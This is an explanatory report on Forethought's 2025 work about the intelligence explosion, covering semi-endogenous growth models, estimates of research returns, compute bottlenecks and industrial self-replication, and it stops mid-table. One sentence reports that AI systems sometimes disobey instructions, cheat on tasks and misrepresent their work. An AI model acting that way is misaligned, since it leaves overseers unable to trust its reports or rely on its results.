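# Forethought on the intelligence explosion and its economics, March to mid-2025

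## Background, and the argument for a century of technology in a decade

Forethought is a research nonprofit in Oxford that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the group, which started work in mid-2024. It launched publicly on 11 March 2025 and released the paper that set its agenda, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the same day. In it, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade.

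More papers followed through August. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill published *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* on 17 March, and Daniel Eth and Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* on 26 March. Two days later Forethought published a companion piece on whether the need to retrain models from scratch would block such an explosion. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April, and Davidson and Hadshar published *The Industrial Explosion* in May. In August Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how quick and big a software explosion would be, MacAskill began the essay series *Better Futures*, and Davidson asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

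An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself. It is a software intelligence explosion if it comes only from better algorithms, data and methods, with the stock of computer chips fixed. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across fields such as medicine, materials and computing. An industrial explosion is a sustained rise in the growth rate of physical production, as machines build more machines without human labour. A century of technological progress in a decade would be a technology explosion, and the argument for it does not depend on a software intelligence explosion or on robot factories.

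It does depend on a growth model, which economists call semi-endogenous:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of technology. A is the level of technology, roughly how much an economy can produce from given inputs. S is research effort, counted in researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work: at λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers working at once speed research up only about thirtyfold. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the value of λ and estimated β from data for 1930 to 2015. With the number of researchers growing 4% a year, technology then grows at a steady 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A "century" of progress is a hundred years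 of growth at that rate, which leaves A about 3.5 times higher.

### From 25-fold growth to three hundred years

AI research effort is the research-relevant thinking done by all AI systems, measured as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that, as of early 2025, it was growing at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year.

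The tenfold figure rests mostly on a fall in prices. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model of late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) at launch. By early 2025, a small open model from Meta beat its score on a broad knowledge test for about four cents per million. The two authors also make a theoretical argument that training was getting more than ten times more effective each year, and that each doubling in effectiveness should roughly halve running costs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a scaling result they cite in a footnote implies that halving the running cost takes a fourfold training gain. That would reduce the tenfold figure to about threefold and the 25-fold figure to about eightfold, though a board game experiment cited beside it points the other way. On the other hand, the 25-fold figure leaves out improvements after the main training run, which Anthropic informally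 put at another threefold a year, and it counts only more copies of a model, not smarter ones.

Forethought's headline claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort comes from dividing AI's annual growth rate of 2,400% by the human rate of 4%. Measured in doublings per year, AI effort is still growing about 80 times faster.

Fast growth in AI research effort makes little difference until AI supplies a serious share of the world's research, so the second premise concerns human parity, when AI research effort equals that of all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades. As evidence, they note that the best models went from near-random scores to outperforming PhD-level experts on a set of science questions within 18 months, and matched specialists on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. The length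 of task that models could complete was doubling every seven months, which on a naive extrapolation meant month-long tasks within three to six years. This is decent evidence about short, well-defined tasks, but they admit that research mostly involves other work, such as choosing directions, coordinating with other teams and waiting days for results. The current web text of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is a little more cautious than the original PDF. It changes the timeframe for AI matching the best human researchers from "within the coming years" to "within the coming decade or two", and adds that returns to scaling up the main training run may be diminishing.

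The decade is counted from parity, not from 2025. In the paper's deliberately conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at parity for lack of electrical power, and there is no software feedback loop, in which AI improvements speed up further improvements. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and computing power for running models doubles each year. Together these give fivefold growth a year, or about ten million-fold (10⁷) over the decade. (A later paragraph of the paper gives "ten billion-fold" for this case, which does not match its own table.) In the aggressive scenario, with a feedback loop and room to scale, growth stays at 25-fold a year and reaches about 10¹⁴-fold over the decade.

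For technology to advance ten times faster from the first day, S has to jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold. To hold that speed for ten years while ideas get harder to find, S must then grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29. A century of technology in a decade therefore requires S to grow about 620-fold in total, far less than ten-million-fold.

The equation also has an exact solution for any path of effort. Set A to 1 at the start and measure S in multiples of today's human effort:

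A^β = 1 + β × 0.0125 × ∫S^λ dt

The paper's arithmetic holds up when recalculated from this formula. The recalculated figures below do not appear in the paper. Suppose total effort starts at twice the human level, with people and AI contributing equally, and then rises at a steady exponential rate. For a thousandfold rise over ten years, the integral is about 574, so A^2.4 is 1 + 0.03 × 574, or about 18.2, and A is about 3.35. At 1.25% a year, that would have taken 97 years. A 620-fold rise gives only 88 years, so a century of progress in the decade requires close to a thousandfold rise, or one doubling a year, which matches the paper's numerical solution of the model. A 10⁷ rise gives 297 years, against the paper's "more than three hundred".

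The unfriendly scenario assumes that power shortages stop training runs from growing but that computing power for running models still grows a thousandfold, which is odd because both need chips and electricity. If that computing power stops growing too, research effort still rises 10⁴-fold from algorithms alone, and the decade yields about 143 years of progress. But if gains in training efficiency also carry over to running costs at the weaker rate in the footnote, effort rises only a hundredfold and the decade yields about 57 years. Chip stocks would have to stop growing just as AI researchers become worth having, which seems unlikely, but under these premises the decade falls short of a century of progress even before accounting for limits from laboratory work.

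### Experiments, equipment and waiting

The equation treats research as thinking alone. Real research also needs physical labour, equipment and time. Much of it has to happen in order, and some steps, such as a five-year drug trial, can't be rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these constraints will slow progress, but doubt they will slow it enough to prevent a century of technological progress in a decade.

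They reply first that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Researchers in laboratory fields could also reanalyse old data and use simulations. They expect experiments to improve greatly too, because when equipment is scarce and thinking costs almost nothing, it makes sense to put the equivalent of millions of years of labour into designing each experiment and interpreting its results. It also makes sense to spend heavily on more equipment, operated by people and later by robots. Finally, they argue that human brains did not evolve to do science, while developers can train an AI solely for that purpose, give it expertise in many fields, and have it work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

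The reply about averages is weaker than it sounds, because A measures productivity across the economy, not the number of discoveries. As the paper notes, a sector whose productivity rises sharply can shrink as a share of the economy if people do not want much more of its product. Even a thousand years of progress in number theory might raise A very little.

They do have a calculation for better experiments. They split research effort into thinking and physical inputs, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 (labour is about 70% of research spending in US data), and hold the physical part fixed. They conclude that, under that assumption, a century of technology takes perhaps ten times more growth in thinking, or 10,000-fold in all. The exact solution is nearer 35,000-fold, still far below 10⁷.

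But this result depends mostly on the paper's choice of functional form, which fixes the elasticity of substitution (σ), a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 1. At that value, enough extra thought can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. If σ is below 1, physical inputs set a ceiling on effective research. For illustration, if σ were 0.5 (not an estimate), with the same weights and physical inputs held at today's level, no amount of thinking could raise effective research above 3.3 times today's level. Expanding laboratories and technicians tenfold over the decade would allow at most about 36 years' worth of progress. The case for a century of progress in a decade survives this objection only if σ is close to 1 or equipment is built very quickly, and the paper has no direct evidence on either.

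Work that must happen in sequence is a separate problem, and MacAskill and Moorhouse make their largest concession about it in a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell. The growth rate of technology may rise only with the logarithm of research effort, because each new wave of researchers finds fewer tasks that it can do in parallel. In that case, if the relationship is calibrated to match λ = 0.75 today, each tenfold rise in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to growth, and seven tenfold rises lift it from 1.5% to 19.6%. A tenfold speed-up needs 15%, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say the margin is thin enough that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find.

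The concession should probably be larger. Growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, growth averages about 10.6%, which is too low to produce a century of technological progress in the decade, even if ideas don't get harder to find. The table gives the recalculated results for the same 10⁷-fold rise in thinking.

| How effort turns into technology | Years of progress in the decade |
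|---|---|
| The paper's equation, thinking only | 297 |
| Physical inputs frozen, σ = 1 | 183 |
| Physical inputs frozen, σ = 0.5 | fewer than 19 |
| Logarithm of effort, ideas no harder to find | 70 |
| Logarithm of effort, β = 2.4 | 35 |

Every row exceeds the ten years of progress that a decade would bring without AI, though the lowest is slightly less than double that. Whether the decade brings 35 years of progress or 300 depends on the shape of a curve far outside the range where anyone has observed it. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, and the forecast extrapolates from that to a ten-millionfold increase.

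Trammell has since developed the footnote into a full argument in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the standard models let technology advance arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once, which he finds implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Research can therefore absorb only a limited amount of effort at any moment, and only what he calls parallelization technology (accurate simulators, faster chips, software that coordinates teams of AI agents) can raise that limit.

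The outcome depends on how quickly that technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than their number grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem for a fixed time and noting when extra agents mostly repeat one another.

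He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from people to AI may bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. They may also become individually smarter, and his limit does not apply to that. A century of progress in a decade is also a more modest target than endless acceleration, since on the paper's equation ten years at a constant 250 times today's research effort would be enough. The premise therefore depends on whether world science, reorganised around AI, could usefully absorb something like 250 times its present workforce. That seems easy to believe in mathematics, but not in drug development.

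Other economists have made the same point by looking at research tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back progress. On that view, a single economy-wide λ hides most of what matters. According to the essay *Does AI speed up research?*, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of the AI evaluation group METR compare an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. Returns diminish sharply once the robot has picked all the apples it can reach. In March 2026, what agents could achieve on leading algorithms was worth about a week of professional work. This is a good reason to doubt that many copies of a weak researcher can match a strong one, but it applies less after parity, when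 by definition AI can do nearly all the thinking that people can.

Forum commenters have put the coordination objection more bluntly, saying that a thousand AI research groups might have the same twenty insights fifty times over. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to falling average ability as the profession grew. Copies of a model do not get worse as they multiply, so λ for AI might be closer to 1. However, identical copies tend to share blind spots, which Trammell regards as a severe limitation of present systems.

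### The evidence since March 2025

The assumption that algorithms would keep improving has held up well. The unfriendly scenario requires gains of 2.5-fold a year, and the paper estimated the trend for training at threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated about sixfold.

Training compute has turned out to matter less than the paper's trend lines implied. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*,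 a post on the forum LessWrong. 10²⁶ operations is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, whereas growth of 4.5-fold a year would have meant a factor of about 400. The comparison is loose, since the 4.5-fold trend describes the largest runs and some of Anthropic's may have been bigger. Even so, the idea that AI could keep improving after training runs stop growing looks much less hypothetical than it did in March 2025. This does not show that progress could continue without chips, since Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers need it to find better algorithms.

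MacAskill and Moorhouse also predicted that fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, with mathematics first on their list, would speed up more than fields that need slow experiments. In November 2026 mathematicians got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. The same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In December Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse were right about mathematics, and early, but mathematics is also the easiest test of their prediction, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it.

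Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This does not refute a forecast that starts at parity. But so far AI has proved famous theorems while A, which stands for productivity, has barely risen, as we would expect if the reply about averages is weak. Official statistics may miss part of the boom. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that they understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. But that income comes from designing and selling chips, so the estimate does not show how much more productive the chips have made anyone else.

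## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario leaves out any feedback from better AI to faster AI research, which was the subject of much of Forethought's other work in 2025. The key term in that work is ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", meaning AI that can do all AI research and development. A company with ASARA could use better software to run more and better automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further.

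The new workforce would be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes a model about 500,000. That makes 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Frontier companies employ thousands. (The paper is not independent of Forethought, since Davidson and Eth are among its authors, alongside senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.)

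Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare the software loop with two slower ones, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Training a new model takes about three months, producing a new chip in quantity takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Leaving aside regulation and other human constraints, they give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. The software loop would still probably start first and give the least warning.

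### The condition for acceleration

The growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse applied to the whole economy also describes AI research, if A stands for the quality of AI software:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

While people do the research, effort S depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so S = kA for some constant k. Substituting this in gives

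Ȧ/A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, or in Forethought's notation, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

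Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists, because the calculation is the same whoever does the research. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
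| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is a 28% annual improvement in algorithms divided by 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely on it. They then adjust the estimates by judgement. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run might double r, and so might new capabilities, which efficiency data don't measure. That gives a range of 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in a software explosion would lack the growing supply of chips that past researchers had for experiments. The adjustments are about as large as the spread in the data, and 1 is in the middle of the final range.

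Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates in 2025, using published papers to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three branches of AI, with 90% intervals as wide as 0.4 to 2.7. The interval for language models is the only one entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above 1.

Chan and colleagues work through what such values would mean. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the doubling before it. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, progress is ten times faster after about nine doublings, which take

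4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The starting point is cautious, because it gives millions of new AI researchers no immediate effect, but the value of λ is not cautious. It is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas λ should capture the output lost when researchers duplicate each other's work. With r unchanged but λ at 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ strongly affects how fast it accelerates.

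The equation also breaks down soon afterwards. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Software would become infinitely good less than two months after progress becomes ten times faster. Nobody expects that, so a forecast needs to include a limit on how much software can improve.

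### How much progress fits into a year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden define ASARA more concretely, as AI that replaces each human researcher with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking thirty times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. They assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, partly because five AI researchers in a survey expected overall progress to speed up between 2 and 20 times. They start r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and let it fall to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first ASARA.

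They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress means what chips and software together have recently produced in a year. They attribute half of that to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

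Some of these results nearly restate the inputs. The paper puts the probability that progress will go on accelerating after the initial jump at about 60%, but it also spreads r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58% of that scale lies above 1. Effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by gains from better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year, so a ceiling 16 orders of magnitude away allows at most 16 years of progress. This is why the paper rules out thirty years of progress in one year without a new paradigm.

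Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork significantly influences their results and that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The least certain input is the distance to the ceiling. They estimate that matching the efficiency of human learning would take about four orders of magnitude of improvement, and they get the rest of the distance by listing further gains that seem plausible. On the other hand, they assume the number of chips stays constant, which is unlikely.

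### Whether research would run short of chips

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation for laboratories, their model sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1, here between thinking and computing power. Sceptics doubt this most of all, because AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and a σ below 1 would put a ceiling on the pace of progress with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson calculated the limits in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving the two inputs equal weight:

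| σ | Fastest possible software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the sceptical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved even tenfold. They also noted that, of all software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. That would be an odd coincidence if experiments didn't matter much.

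Davidson replies that studies of factories are a poor guide. They cover settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by orders of magnitude, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ over longer periods are closer to 1, because firms find ways to use whatever they have most of, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in weeks. He also finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only six times faster, which is the ceiling at σ = 0.71.

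Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so neither input is really fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those if the largest runs grow to match. But Davidson points out that over the past decade training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments, and software progress did not slow down. This is decent evidence against a σ near zero, but not against a σ of 0.7.

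He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude within a year.

The only direct attempt to measure σ in AI research settled very little, because the estimate depends heavily on the model used. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have shifted strongly towards chips. A simple model based on this reasoning gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that computing power would not be a bottleneck. When they assumed that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models,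 they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. They also had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they admit that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" as a result.

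Even if σ is exactly 1, doubling the researchers without doubling the chips less than doubles research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, which would cut their estimates of r to a third of their headline values and put all of them below 1. Davidson and Houlden make a similar reduction, but they offset it by raising r to account for AI becoming smarter, not just more numerous. Much of the disagreement about r is over the size of that increase, and there is hardly any data on it.

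The first months after ASARA might not settle the question either, because different values of σ can produce the same initial speed-up. On a rough calculation, 900 times as much cognitive labour would speed up progress eightfold if σ = 1 and progress rose with about the 0.3 power of labour, and adding more labour would continue to help. With equal weights and no duplication, σ = 0.8 gives the same eightfold speed-up, but progress could then never exceed sixteen times today's pace.

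### Training time

Even with enough chips, each generation of AI must be trained before it can help design the next, and training runs can take three months or more. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, which is shorter than such a training run.

Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Developers can improve an existing model through fine-tuning and better tools, and they can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some software progress goes into shortening training, and their broad conclusions held. But nobody knows how short training runs can get before the trained models get worse.

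Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that progress can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time, the time the loop takes to go round once, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, this cannot happen, however much each generation improves on the last. An equation like Ȧ = c · A^(1+λ−β) hides this condition because it treats improvement as continuous.

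Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, though the standard equation makes this seem impossible. In Ord's counterexample, Ȧ = A · log A, software quality grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. Living through this might be just as alarming. Ord adds that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has properly modelled AI becoming more intelligent. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence.

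### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

AI research could begin to accelerate before AI does all of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for acceleration that also covers partial automation. Three elasticities must multiply to more than 1: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to better algorithms. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Under full automation, with S = kA, the last two multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

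Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI research to speed itself up, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make the research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, but they think the true number has been rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

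They also explain how an acceleration could start and then stall. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the others come to dominate the cost. Code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity, for instance, can become at most twice as efficient. AI might also become very good at optimising algorithms without improving much at work whose results are slow or hard to check. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects a software explosion altogether, partly because progress needs real-world data as well as chips for experiments. That objection is stronger for biology than for AI research, where, as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents can quickly test whether a change worked.

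A software loop too weak to accelerate on its own could still accelerate in combination with the chip loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain that the r values of different loops add up, so a software loop at 0.7 and a chip design loop at 0.5 would accelerate together, though neither would alone. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek developed the general theory in a July 2026 paper. According to Chan and colleagues, that paper found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks resist automation.

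So far, AI does only part of the work by itself. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The rise was rapid, but its direct effect is still modest. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.35 times faster.

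The remaining work includes tasks that AI cannot yet do reliably, or at all. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. The tasks AI does worst will hold up the rest. Chan and colleagues also note that success on benchmarks does not always make real work more productive.

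The gap may not last long. Since 2024, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects that last several months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative.

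## How fast automated industry could grow

A software explosion would leave the world with much better AI but the same mines, factories and power stations. Physical production grows slowly today because, as Damon Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an extra factory is of little use without workers to staff it. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need, the workforce could grow as fast as the machinery.

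This loop can run without new ideas, because twice as many robots, factories and power plants can make twice as much. Growth would then be exponential even if technology stayed the same, and would accelerate if technology improved. The software loop depends on new ideas and accelerates only if r is above 1. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for industry than for software.

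The main estimate comes from Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note they posted to forums in June for comment. They expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion because thinking is easier to automate than manual work. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, produces plenty of documents to train on, and avoids the difficulty of handling physical objects. They also expect industry to move more slowly at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

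### Three stages

The explosion would begin with AI making human workers more productive. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time, and AI would also reorganise their factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate gains of twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs, which they multiply and round to about tenfold. They base the worker and firm estimates on existing differences in performance. A worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, and a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.

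Tenfold is probably too high for the United States. Good firms do well partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the gains counts some of them twice. Doubling the manual workforce also doubles output only if the new workers have machines to use. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* added that metal and chemical plants already run day and night. Davidson was unsure whether instructions alone could raise ordinary workers to the level of the best, but he agreed that the gain could be larger in poor countries.

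In the next stage robots replace the workers. A single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a network of factories making parts for one another could. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. One compares the equipment and buildings that American manufacturers own with what they add in value each year, using 2022 data:

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

(The paper prints these figures in billions, but they are trillions.) The paper cuts the 2.1-year estimate to a year or less because AI managers might get two to four times as much out of the same equipment. The division ignores compounding, which would shorten the 2.1 years to about 1.4, and depreciation, which would lengthen the time again. It also leaves out the power stations, mines and railways that factories rely on.

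The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which its owner might spread over ten years. If the robot stock doubles every year, the factory has to pay for itself in one year, which makes that part of the robot's cost ten times higher. Factories also take one or two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one year because part of the production cost is human thinking, which AI would replace.

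They summarise this as a doubling about once a year, although the appendix ends with "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". One year looks like the fast end of their evidence. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two. Both methods also assume that all output goes into further growth. Davidson acknowledged in the comments that if people keep consuming 80% of it, doublings take five times as long.

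The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines could assemble almost any structure. Small things tend to reproduce quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar consider bacteria too simple to rebuild an economy, so they use flies and rats, which have brains, to argue for doubling times of days or weeks. They first called this an upper bound on speed. When a commenter asked why evolution would have found the fastest possible design, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but noted that fruit flies may be unable to rebuild an economy.

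Another commenter argued that energy could limit how fast industry grows. Most animals eat compounds that other organisms have already made, so they need only about 1 megajoule to build a kilogram of new body. Making a kilogram of machinery from rock takes about 100 megajoules. Industrial equipment handles roughly 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, so it would need between four months and three years to process enough energy to build its own replacement. Davidson replied that duckweed, a floating plant, makes its own food and still doubles in days. But duckweed builds itself from air, water and dissolved salts, so it is weak evidence about machines that have to smelt ore.

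### How doublings get shorter

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to fall through Wright's law, which says that a product gets cheaper by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same output can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Halving costs takes about three doublings of cumulative production across the whole economy, between one and ten for chemicals, and only 0.2 for computer chips. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but hasn't published its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings.

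The table shows what that range implies if the first doubling takes a year. These figures do not appear in the paper.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time to expand a thousandfold | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 9 hours |
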